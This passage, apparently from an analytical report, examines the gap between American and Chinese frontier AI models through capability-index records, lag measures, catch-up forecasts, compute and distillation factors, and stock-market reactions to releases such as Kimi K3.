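| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 2.0 | Kimi K3 | 217 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 1.2 | Kimi K3 | 161 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 2.3 | None by September 1 | – |
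| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 3.2 | None by September 1 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 0.8 | None by September 1 | – |

On average, the 17 steps came 52 days apart and added 2.1 points each. Four were smaller than 1 point, well within the error of the scores. Without those four, the frontier moved about every two months. Fable 5.2's step was the largest since o1's in December 2024.

Chinese developers had matched 14 of the 17 records by September 1, taking a median of 186 days, or about six months. The true median is probably a little longer, because this figure excludes the three unmatched records. One of these, set by GPT-5.4 Pro, had stood for 180 days. But the strict comparison of scores lengthens some of the delays. Kimi K2 Thinking scored less than a point below o3, so o3 counts as unmatched until Kimi K2.5 came out 82 days later.

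Larger steps did not reliably take longer to match. DeepSeek took 130 days to pass o1-mini, which had raised the record by 6.6 points, while GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point gain took 182 days to match. One strong Chinese release often matches several records at once, and just eight models made all 14 matches. The size of Fable 5.2's step is so far a poor guide to how long its lead will last.

### The chance of a wider gap in three months

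Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model 5 ECI points behind the frontier on September 1, and added that "the gap resets every release cycle." Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that day. It later scored 166, nearly 9 points above Kimi K3.

Measured from the first day of each month from January 2024 to June 2026, China's score gap was wider three months later in 19 of 30 cases, or 63 percent. This is a rough estimate because the three-month periods overlap, so they contain about as much information as ten separate quarters. If the gap widened in six of ten independent quarters, a 95 percent interval for the underlying chance of widening would run from about 31 to 83 percent.

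Over the whole period, though, the gap shrank from 9.2 points to 5.2. It widened more often than it narrowed, but by an average of only 1.9 points, compared with 4.0 points when it narrowed. DeepSeek-R1 alone raised the best Chinese score by 6.6 points in January 2025.

The chance also depends on how wide the gap already is:

| Score gap at the start | Cases | Wider three months later |
|---|---|---|
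| Under 6 points | 13 | 12 |
| 6 points or more | 17 | 7 |

A small gap usually means that a strong Chinese model has just come out and the next American one hasn't. After Fable 5.2, the gap is above 6 points even if K3.1 Pro scores as high as 166. That suggests about a 40 percent chance, not 63, that the gap will be even wider three months later. The estimate is weak because the 6-point dividing line is arbitrary, the cases are few, and the American record has recently risen about twice as fast as it did in the period those cases come from.

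The gap widened less often when measured in months, with the backward lag longer three months later in 14 of the 30 cases. Between November 1, 2025 and February 1, 2026, for example, the score gap grew from 5.3 to 6.9 points while the backward lag fell from 199 days to 178. Kimi K2.5 had brought China up to a more recent American level, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the frontier score by more than China's had risen. A claim that China is catching up or falling behind over a few months can therefore be right on one measure and wrong on the other.

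### Models that the public can't use

All of these counts start from public releases, which can come months after the developer first has the model. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview in late February 2026, six weeks before selected partners and more than three months before Fable 5 became the first model of this class released to the public. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, with a 90 percent range from 158 to 166, by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

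On March 1, the public frontier was GPT-5.3 Codex, 8.0 points ahead of the best Chinese model. Counting Mythos Preview, which was not yet public, at 161 would have made the gap 12.8 points. This hidden lead lasted until April 23, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7. The hidden lead hardly affects the backward lag of a model that scores well below 161. For Kimi K3, counting from Mythos Preview's first internal use instead of GPT-5.4 Pro's release adds only nine days to the lag.

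The choice of date matters much more for a follower that reaches Mythos Preview's level. Suppose that one had done so on November 1, 2026:

| Starting date | Lag, months |
|---|---|
| Internal use of Mythos Preview, February 24 | 8.2 |
| Partners' access to Mythos Preview, April 7 | 6.8 |
| First public model at that level (GPT-5.5 Pro), April 23 | 6.3 |
| Public release of Fable 5, June 9 | 4.8 |

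An analyst who counts only public models should use GPT-5.5 Pro's date, because the first company to reach a capability level sets the frontier. The last row compares only Anthropic's own products, and the comparison is loose, since scaling01 thinks Fable 5 was probably a smaller model trained from Mythos Preview. The newer pair is easier to compare because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable.

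An earlier case is OpenAI's o3, which Chinese developers have since matched. Epoch AI lists its publication date as December 20, 2024 and its release date as April 16, 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it 9.4 months after release, or 13.2 months after publication. The longer figure assumes that OpenAI's December version was already as capable as the one it released. Other delays before public release have been short. Mantell and Stewart report that Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026 and released it to the public 13 days later.

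Chinese developers also hold models for some time before release, so it would be unfair to count from internal use on the American side only. The lag between the two countries' internal models is

internal lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

If American and Chinese labs wait equally long to release their models, the delays cancel out. scaling01 suggests that American labs' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true lag. Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how long their delays are.

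In July, scaling01 argued that K3 seemed so close partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models, given the uncertain legal position of models with dangerous cyber and biological abilities. The releases of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra partly support this, since they raised the public frontier from 5 points above K3 to almost 12. scaling01 also presumed that both models were already finished in July, which is less certain. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro in October, and it passed both models on the Artificial Analysis index, so withheld models can't fully explain China's strong results there.

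### Withdrawals and pauses

The gap between the models that customers can use may narrow even if the follower makes no progress. According to the market commentary *Play It Again; China's Fast-Follower Playbook Reaches AI* (2026), which cites a statement by Anthropic, the US government issued an export-control directive three days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer worldwide. It restored access on July 1, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

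During those 19 days, the best American model on general sale was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 points, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5. The best Chinese model was still Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6. The gap between available models therefore fell from 8.9 points to 8.2, even though the best Chinese score hadn't improved. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same weeks, but it scored below Qwen3.7-Max and so didn't affect the gap.

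The effect was small because OpenAI had a model almost as good. It would also be small if Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.2, since *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the leaders on the ECI. Epoch AI's lag calculation ignores withdrawals because it uses the highest score reached so far. An analyst who counted from Fable 5's return instead of its launch would get a shorter lag for K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, 15 days rather than 37.

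A pause in releases has a slower effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If the public record stayed at 174 for six months while the best Chinese model improved at 14 points a year, the public score gap would shrink by 7 points. Anthropic's unreleased models could also improve by 7 points in that time, leaving the internal gap unchanged.

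OpenAI and Google can still raise the public frontier during Anthropic's pause, so how much the pause narrows the gap depends on how many of the next records Anthropic would have set. Anthropic set only three of the 17 records in the table, compared with OpenAI's twelve, but those three, by Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, are all among the last four.

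## Forecasting when the follower will catch up

A common way to forecast a catch-up date is to fit a trend line to the scores of each country's best models and extend both lines until they cross. If the lines are *D* points apart today, and the frontier's line rises *b* points a year while the follower's rises *d*, they will cross after *D*/(*d* − *b*) years if *d* is greater than *b*, and never otherwise.

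When the follower will catch up depends on how much faster it is improving than the leader, and that difference is usually small and hard to measure. In July 2026, scaling01 found that Z.ai's models were gaining 16.2 ECI points a year and OpenAI's 14.3. At those rates, Z.ai would need more than four years to close an 8-point gap. If Z.ai's true rate were one point lower, it would need about nine. A single model can also change the measured rate a lot. Including Mythos Preview raised Anthropic's from 18.1 to 25 points a year.

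Forecasts based on trend lines can also be wrong when the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI found that models without the reasoning step have improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the overall frontier. A forecaster who extended the slower trend from September 2024 would have underestimated the frontier two years later by about 16 points.

### The choice of index decides the answer

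scaling01 extended the American and Chinese trends on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027, although a note at the end of the same article says early 2027. Moonshot's own trend passes Anthropic's in February 2027. On the ECI, Chinese models never catch up.

The first forecast requires Chinese models to improve only modestly faster than American ones. The trend-line lag on the Artificial Analysis index was 2.9 months in July 2026. To close it by November 2027, Chinese models would have to improve about 18 percent faster. If they improved only 9 percent faster, they would catch up in March 2029.

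By scaling01's estimate, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on this index since autumn 2025, despite having less computing power. Possible reasons, scaling01 suggests, are that following is easier than leading, that the index tests visible skills labs can train for, and that Chinese labs have learned from American models' outputs. The comparison also uses the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, and luck may have played a part.

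Several of these factors would help a follower approach the leader but not overtake it. A lab that learns from a stronger rival has less to learn as it gets closer, so its progress should slow before it catches up. That makes the 2027 crossover doubtful even if the recent trend is real.

### When China will match Mythos Preview

Forecasting the forward lag requires only the follower's trend line and a fixed target. scaling01 chose Mythos Preview as the target, which has an estimated ECI score of 161. The Chinese trend reaches that score on March 7, 2027, which is 11 months after Anthropic launched the model in April 2026. The 90 percent band runs from December 28, 2026 to June 18, 2027, or about 9 to 14 months after the launch.

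The band covers only the uncertainty in the Chinese trend line. It holds Mythos Preview's score fixed at 161, although scaling01's range for that score is 158 to 166. At Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year, a target of 166 would take about four months longer to reach than 161.

The forecasts for individual labs are earlier than the national one. Moonshot's trend reaches 161 on December 23, 2026, and Z.ai's on December 31. Neither lab's date can be right if the national one is, because China reaches a level as soon as its first lab does. The forecasts probably differ because Kimi K3 scored well above the national trend line. Starting from K3's actual score in July and adding 14 points a year also gives a date in December.

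Moonshot may already have matched Mythos Preview, ahead of all these dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on October 23, six and a half months after Mythos Preview's launch. Epoch AI's later data raised Fable 5's score by about 2.5 points, so Mythos Preview would probably score about 163 on the same scale. K3.1 Pro would have to score nearly 6 points higher than K3 to match it. K3.1 Pro beat the much stronger Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, but K3 had also done better on that index than on the ECI.

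### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the lag itself instead of the scores. Dborin measured how far open-weight models had trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on December 3, 2026.

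On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, by Raschka's calculation. Even when Moonshot released the model's weights in November, the lag was about two months, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's in April.

Dborin did not take the date very seriously. The same article repeated the calculation on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. Open models went from 15 months behind on coding to one or two, while their lag on most of the other measures grew moderately. The headline forecast therefore extended a trend that came largely from coding.

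Dario Amodei made the opposite mistake. According to Gordon, he had not expected a Chinese model as close to the frontier as Kimi K3 before January 2027. K3 was less surprising on the ECI, where its lag was near the short end of the range Epoch AI recorded for China from 2023 through 2025.

Two older forecasts also had China narrowing the gap. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind and that the lag was getting shorter. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the same range eleven months later. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explains a prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The prediction requires first place on a broad ranking, so K3's win in front-end coding doesn't count. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro came within 3 points of first place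 in October.

These are too few cases to rank forecasting methods. Still, a forecast that the lag would stay between four and eight months would have done about as well on the ECI as any forecast of a trend.

### Computing power and money

By late November 2026, some analysts expected the lag to grow, based on China's access to American technology rather than trend lines. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Chinese developers had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers outside China, and the outputs of American models. Washington and the American labs moved against all three that month. Parekh describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months, which Ahmed gives as an upper limit. Training a large model takes months, so any effect on test scores should appear mainly in 2027.

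China was already short of computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out how many Huawei chips would fill them. They put the capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

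According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data center had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, so Horinger is about 27 months behind. Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than that.

The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If both hold, the site will go from 7 percent of the largest data center's capacity to less than 3 percent, though another Chinese site may be larger by then. A single site is also an imperfect guide to a country. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's total computing capacity and that American models are six to nine months ahead.

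Better Chinese chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine.

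American export policy could change China's supply of computing power much faster than Chinese chipmakers can. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain as much computing power as its own chipmakers could supply only in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Money is scarcer in China too. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) cites estimates that American AI companies raised more than $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026, while Chinese startups raised barely a tenth of that. Yap also writes that China's lag has fallen from seven months to four since the start of 2026, but the figures don't show this, because seven months is Epoch AI's average for China and four months is its average for open-weight models.

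### Copying, distillation and efficiency

If Chinese developers are years behind in computing power but their models are only months behind, they must be getting more out of each chip or borrowing from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether these methods can make up for having a tenth of the frontier's computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. By the essay's test, a method must help the poorer lab more than the richer one, because a method that helps both equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

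Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs will make discoveries faster than richer ones. Scarcity encourages poorer labs to look for savings, and DeepSeek has invented several influential techniques. But testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and richer labs can pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

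Copying the leaders' methods takes fewer resources than developing them. Within months of OpenAI's o1, several other labs had built reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of o1's training computation, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving meanwhile. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially from open-weight models.

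Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing explanation for how poorer labs keep up. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion from Claude. The evidence on how much computing power distillation saves is patchy, but Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the amount needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

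Distillation has limits, and smaller distilled models can score well below the original. R1 scored 71.5 percent on the science test GPQA, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Developers also need their own trial-and-error training to build strong reasoning models, and the leaders can keep their best models private. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting "capabilities worth billions" from American models since 2024. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

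Osmonbekov also describes a way to save computation that doesn't depend on the outputs of American models. A language model's attention mechanism compares each piece of text with the others, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, credits Chinese labs with making these calculations about ten times simpler. The saving for the whole model is smaller, because attention is only part of its computation. By Epoch AI's test, the technique narrows the gap only until American labs adopt it too.

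Epoch AI concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is less sure about later years, when China may make more of its own chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may be widening. AI could also widen the gap, because labs with more computing power can run more AI systems to speed up their research.

### A follower at a fraction of the leader's speed

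Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model of a developer with a fixed budget. The follower moves along the leader's path at a fraction ρ (the Greek letter rho) of its speed. If the two start level at time 0 and the leader's score is *F*(*t*), the follower's is

*G*(*t*) = *F*(*ρt*)

At time *t*, the follower is where the leader was at time *ρt*, so the backward lag is *t* − *ρt* = (1 − *ρ*)*t*. This lag grows steadily whenever *ρ* is less than 1. The follower reaches the leader's current level at time *t*/*ρ*, so the forward lag is (1/*ρ* − 1)*t*. If the follower instead starts with a lag of *L*, its backward lag is *L* + (1 − *ρ*)*t*.

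The value of ρ comes from how fast each side's effective computing power grows. Better chips multiply what a dollar buys by about 1.36 a year, and better algorithms and data multiply the result by 2.8. A developer whose budget never grows therefore gains a factor of 3.8 a year. The leader also triples its spending, so it gains a factor of 11.4. In this model,

*ρ* = ln 3.8 / ln 11.4 ≈ 0.55

After two years, such a follower is 11 months behind looking backward and will need about 20 months to reach the leader's current level.

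China has stayed closer to the frontier than this follower would. At ρ = 0.55, a country level with the United States when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would have been 18 months behind by July 2026, far more than Kimi K3's lag on the ECI. One likely reason is that Chinese budgets have grown too. If a follower doubled its spending each year while the leader tripled its own, ρ would be 0.83 and the lag would grow by two months a year. If both tripled their spending, ρ would be 1 and the lag wouldn't change. Epoch AI tentatively thinks that the overall computing gap hasn't changed much, which would fit a roughly constant lag.

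#### Why one gap closes while another widens

Fogelson and colleagues apply the model to time horizons measured by the research group METR. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, more slowly than scaling01's recent estimate, and that both developers start at GPT-4's level. Their formulas give these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Backward lag, months | Leader's time horizon, hours | Follower's time horizon, hours | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
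|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 51% | 30% |
| 4 | 22 | 11 | 1.3 | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 32 | 123 | 5 | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 43 | 1,324 | 18 | 99.8% | 92% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap rises from about 20 percentage points to 33 and then falls to about 7. A customer who needs only such tasks would eventually see little difference between the two models. But the gap in time horizons and the lag in months both keep growing. Fogelson and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a forecast.

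They prove that the gap always closes on a metric with a ceiling, because both developers approach the same maximum. On a metric that has no ceiling and grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is effective computing power. The logarithm of *C* rises at a steady rate for each developer, and the follower's rate is *ρ* times the leader's. Their values of log log *C* therefore differ by a constant, ln(1/*ρ*), so the gap neither closes nor widens on a metric that grows like log log *C*.

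The ECI has no ceiling and rises roughly in line with log *C*, much faster than log log *C*. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, a follower with ρ = 0.55 gains 7.7, so the gap grows by 6.3. On any fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index, the same follower would eventually approach the leader's score, because neither can score above 100.

But the ceiling can't explain the whole disagreement between the two indexes. In the model, a follower with ρ below 1 never overtakes the leader on any metric, so the model can't produce a crossover in 2027. Even after correcting for the ceiling, scaling01 found that Moonshot and Z.ai had reached higher peak rates of improvement than the American labs. The model also assumes that both sides improve along the same path, but Dborin's results suggest that open-weight developers gained on coding and lost ground on most other skills.

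The model also assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms. If the leaders keep their discoveries secret, the follower's progress slows and ρ falls. Distillation has the opposite effect, but the formula leaves it out.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips can keep a follower behind indefinitely in abilities where more capability is always useful. But when the danger comes from reaching a fixed level, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability, the controls only delay a follower whose chips and algorithms keep improving. A government facing such a danger needs to forecast when the follower will reach that level, which can happen long before it catches up with the frontier.

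## How markets have reacted to news about the gap

Investors with a view on how far China is behind have to trade assets that depend only partly on the gap, such as shares in a developer or a chipmaker, because no security pays out according to the gap itself. Some of these prices have moved sharply after surprising Chinese releases. But other news often arrived on the same day, and the direction of the move hasn't always matched the change in the gap.

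### Prices that might reflect the gap

Shares in Z.ai and MiniMax come closest to a direct bet on Chinese models. Z.ai went public in January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share and at one point reached HK$2,980 (吕, 2026, *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌，稀缺性溢价正加速瓦解*). By November 27 it had fallen back to about HK$350 (每日经济新闻, 2026, *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%*).

A shortage of shares explains part of these swings. Before July 8, investors could freely trade about 11.74 million Z.ai shares, roughly 5 percent of its Hong Kong share capital, according to FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution*. With so few for sale, modest buying can raise the value of the whole company. In June, Li (2026) asked in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom* whether investors were pricing in a real technological shift or just bidding up scarce stock.

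Chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, depend on how much AI developers spend on computing. A strong Chinese model could lower that spending if it shows that developers need fewer chips, or raise it if American labs respond by building more. Investors often treat SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, as a stand-in for OpenAI. Moonshot has no such stand-in. Alibaba and Tencent own stakes in it, but investors valued all of Moonshot at just over $20 billion in May (Fortune, 2026), too little to move the shares of such large companies by much.

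Funding rounds put a price on an unlisted company only when it raises money. According to CoinMarketCap's *Thematic Report* (2026), the latest rounds as of June valued OpenAI at $852 billion on March 31 and Anthropic at $965 billion on May 28. Both valuations predate Kimi K3 in July, so they cannot show how investors reacted to it.

Some brokers and exchanges offer contracts on what an unlisted company will be worth. The $392 billion figure that circulated after K3's launch came from contracts run by the broker IG. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken offers another kind, described in *Trade Anthropic and Open AI at up to 5x leverage*. Kraken ties the price to a smoothed index that it calculates itself, so the price may move too little on the first day after a surprise.

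Prediction markets sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Polymarket has run markets on which company will have the top model on Arena's leaderboard at the end of a month. If a contract that pays $1 for a Chinese win costs 5 cents, traders put the chance at about 5 percent. That price reflects the chance that a Chinese company takes the lead, so it would barely move if China's lag fell from eight months to five. The amounts at stake can also be small. The Information reported trading volume of $3 million on one of Polymarket's popular contracts, about SpaceX's value after its first day on the stock market.

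### How an event study works

An event study tries to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moved a price. The analyst uses earlier days to estimate how a stock usually moves with the wider market, then predicts its return on the day of the news:

predicted return = *α* + *β* × market return

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Here *α* is the stock's average daily drift, which is usually close to zero, and *β* is how far the stock tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent. Suppose *α* is zero and *β* is 1.5. If the market falls 2 percent and the stock falls 10 percent, the predicted return is −3 percent and the abnormal return is −7 percent. The analyst then checks whether an abnormal return of that size is unusual for that stock.

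The calculation can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive between the same two closing prices. On June 15, 2026, Z.ai's shares were up 37 percent during trading, as 钛媒体's *大模型港股走强，智谱一度涨超40%* reported. Investors had just learned that a US export order covered Anthropic's Fable 5, and that Z.ai was opening its new GLM-5.2 to every subscriber to its coding plan. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) connected Z.ai's rally with the space Fable 5 had left in the market. But MiniMax also competes with Fable 5, and its shares were up only 2 percent, so most of Z.ai's gain probably came from GLM-5.2 or from something else specific to Z.ai.

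Comparing companies in this way is one remedy. Another is to look at prices minute by minute, which works only if the news came out at an exact time while the market was open. A third is to average the abnormal returns after many similar events, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out. Famous market reactions to Chinese models are too rare to average this way. The two largest were in January 2025 and July 2026.

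### January 27, 2025

American investors did not react strongly to DeepSeek-R1 until a week after its release, once DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's download chart. On January 27, Nvidia fell 17 percent and lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 3.1 percent.

If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the Nasdaq (a *β* of 2), the index's decline accounts for a fall of about 6 percent in Nvidia's shares. The abnormal return was then about −11 percent, or $375 billion of market value. With a *β* of 1, it would be about −14 percent, or $480 billion. Both figures probably understate DeepSeek's effect, because the same news also pulled down the index, of which Nvidia was a large part.

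Even a large abnormal return doesn't show what investors changed their minds about. R1 had been available for a week, so the measured gap was no narrower on January 27 than on the previous trading day. In Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data recalls the fear that more efficient models would need less computing power. That fear would have lowered Nvidia's share price even if an American lab had built the more efficient model.

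Nvidia regained about 9 percent the next day, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. The largest technology companies increased their spending on AI. Ji and Pedone cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that this spending could exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

### July 17, 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in the early hours of July 17, Beijing time, so Asian markets reacted first. The Nvidia and Meta prices below are from 2 p.m. in New York, and the other figures cover the full day.

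| Price | Change on July 17 |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | −28.5% |
| SoftBank | −9.0% |
| TSMC | −7% |
| Meta | −2.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.4% |
| Nvidia | −1.2% |

Gordon (2026) reports most of these moves in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, and also notes that a sell-off in chip stocks had already begun. K3 may have made the sell-off worse, but nobody knows how far TSMC would have fallen without K3. TSMC had also just reported a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit, and part of its 7 percent fall could be a reaction to those results if investors had hoped for better.

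Nvidia is a clearer case. Its shares had the most famous fall after R1, but they hardly moved after K3 beyond the fall in the whole market. When Nvidia was down 1.2 percent, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, was down 1.0 percent. Nvidia's abnormal return was therefore −0.2 percent with a *β* of 1 and +0.8 percent with a *β* of 2.

In a later article on the Chinese labs, Gordon puts Nvidia's loss in market value much higher, at almost $600 billion. A 1.2 percent fall would amount to that only if Nvidia were worth $50 trillion. Its shares could have dropped further before the close, but the main index of chip stocks ended the day down only 1.6 percent. The $600 billion may cover a longer stretch of the sell-off, or it may be the January 2025 loss repeated by mistake.

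### The $392 billion fall

The widely quoted loss of $392 billion comes from the prices of the broker IG's contracts on OpenAI and Anthropic, which IG analyst Tony Sycamore reported in *Kimi K3 shock*.

| Company | Peak in June | July 16, before K3 | July 21 | Change after K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.22 trillion | $1.789 trillion | $1.557 trillion | −13% |
| OpenAI | $1.75 trillion | $1.322 trillion | $1.163 trillion | −12% |

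The contracts are contracts for difference, so the buyer owns no shares and only gains or loses as the price moves. According to IG's *Pre-IPO CFDs*, each contract gains or loses $10 for every $1 billion change in the company's expected market value, and IG settles it at the company's actual market value at the end of the first day of public trading. Someone who held one Anthropic contract therefore lost $2,320 when the company's implied value fell by $232 billion. The combined $392 billion fall in the two companies' implied values is not the amount investors lost, because their losses depended on how many contracts they held.

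IG gives no trading volumes with these terms, but the terms suggest a small market. For OpenAI, IG requires a deposit of 25 percent on positions of up to five contracts, rising to 100 percent on any above fifty. At the July 21 price, fifty contracts were worth about $580,000. IG also sets the prices itself. Company news and analysts' reports influence them as well as clients' trades, so a price can fall without much selling.

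The fall was too large to come from the difference between IG's buying and selling prices, which is $12 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. The direction of the move is credible, and SoftBank's fall supports it. The size of the move in IG's prices is harder to trust, because other prices for the same company were very different. CoinMarketCap put OpenAI's value at about $830 billion in June, based on sales of existing private shares, while IG's contract peaked that month at more than twice as much. IG's price includes any jump that traders expect on the first day of listing, which could explain some of the difference.

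The contracts also leave out some of the worst outcomes. If a company hasn't gone public by the contract's expiry date, IG cancels any open positions and nobody gains or loses. So if a Chinese rival hurt OpenAI badly enough to make it abandon its listing, holders of open contracts would lose nothing.

The decline began before K3 launched. By then, Anthropic's implied value had already fallen 19 percent from its June peak, and OpenAI's had fallen 24 percent. Less than a third of the total fall from those peaks to July 21 came after the launch. Prices were still falling on July 21, and $78 billion of the $392 billion loss had come in the previous 24 hours.

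By mid-September, Anthropic's expected value had more than recovered. *港股大模型双雄大跌，新融资与海外巨头“减速”信号冲击* (吕, 2026) cites market reports that the company could be worth nearly $2 trillion at listing, more than IG's contract had implied before K3. Anthropic had meanwhile reported quarterly revenue of more than $11.5 billion and its first adjusted operating profit, according to the same article. Those results might have raised its value further without K3, so the recovery doesn't prove that the July reaction was wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026 because doing so would be unwise given the state of AI safety. That delays any comparison of OpenAI's implied value with a real share price.

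### Why Z.ai fell when China gained

Z.ai's shares fell 28.49 percent on July 17 and another 19.56 percent on July 20, the next trading day, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had narrowed China's gap. China AI Dispatch's *The Repricing* calculates that Z.ai lost about $38 billion in market value over the two sessions, nearly twice Moonshot's valuation in May. The first day's fall was the largest in Z.ai's short history as a public company (Tolomia, 2026).

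A Chinese developer's value depends on how much customers will spend on Chinese models and on its share of that spending. One developer's success can therefore lower another's value even if it raises total spending. Suppose, hypothetically, that K3 raised expected spending on Chinese models by 20 percent but cut Z.ai's expected share from 30 percent to 18 percent. For every $100 of spending expected before K3, Z.ai's expected sales would fall from $30 to $21.60, or by 28 percent, and its value could fall by a similar proportion. Moonshot's gain would not show up in any share price.

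Goldman Sachs gave a similar explanation in The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*, attributing the falls in Z.ai and MiniMax shares to worries about unstable pricing and about whether any Chinese leader can stay ahead. K3 cost $2.30 per million tokens, a blended price for input and output that was more than twice that of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so Moonshot wasn't undercutting its rival. Customers might still pay the difference for a better model, and Z.ai would then have to cut its prices or spend heavily to catch up.

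Z.ai's shares had also been unusually expensive. On June 22 the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion ($128 billion), after GLM-5.2 placed second to Fable 5 in Arena's front-end coding ranking (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). K3 took first place in that ranking less than four weeks later.

The supply of Z.ai shares had also grown. On July 8, early investors became free to sell 25.68 million shares, which tripled the number available for trading. Z.ai also raised HK$31.4 billion that month by selling new shares. Neither event explains why the price collapsed on July 17 in particular, but both gave investors more shares to sell when K3 arrived. The prospect of extra supply may have been enough to cause an equally large fall in June. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that Z.ai shares had fallen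 45 percent in two weeks as July 8 approached.

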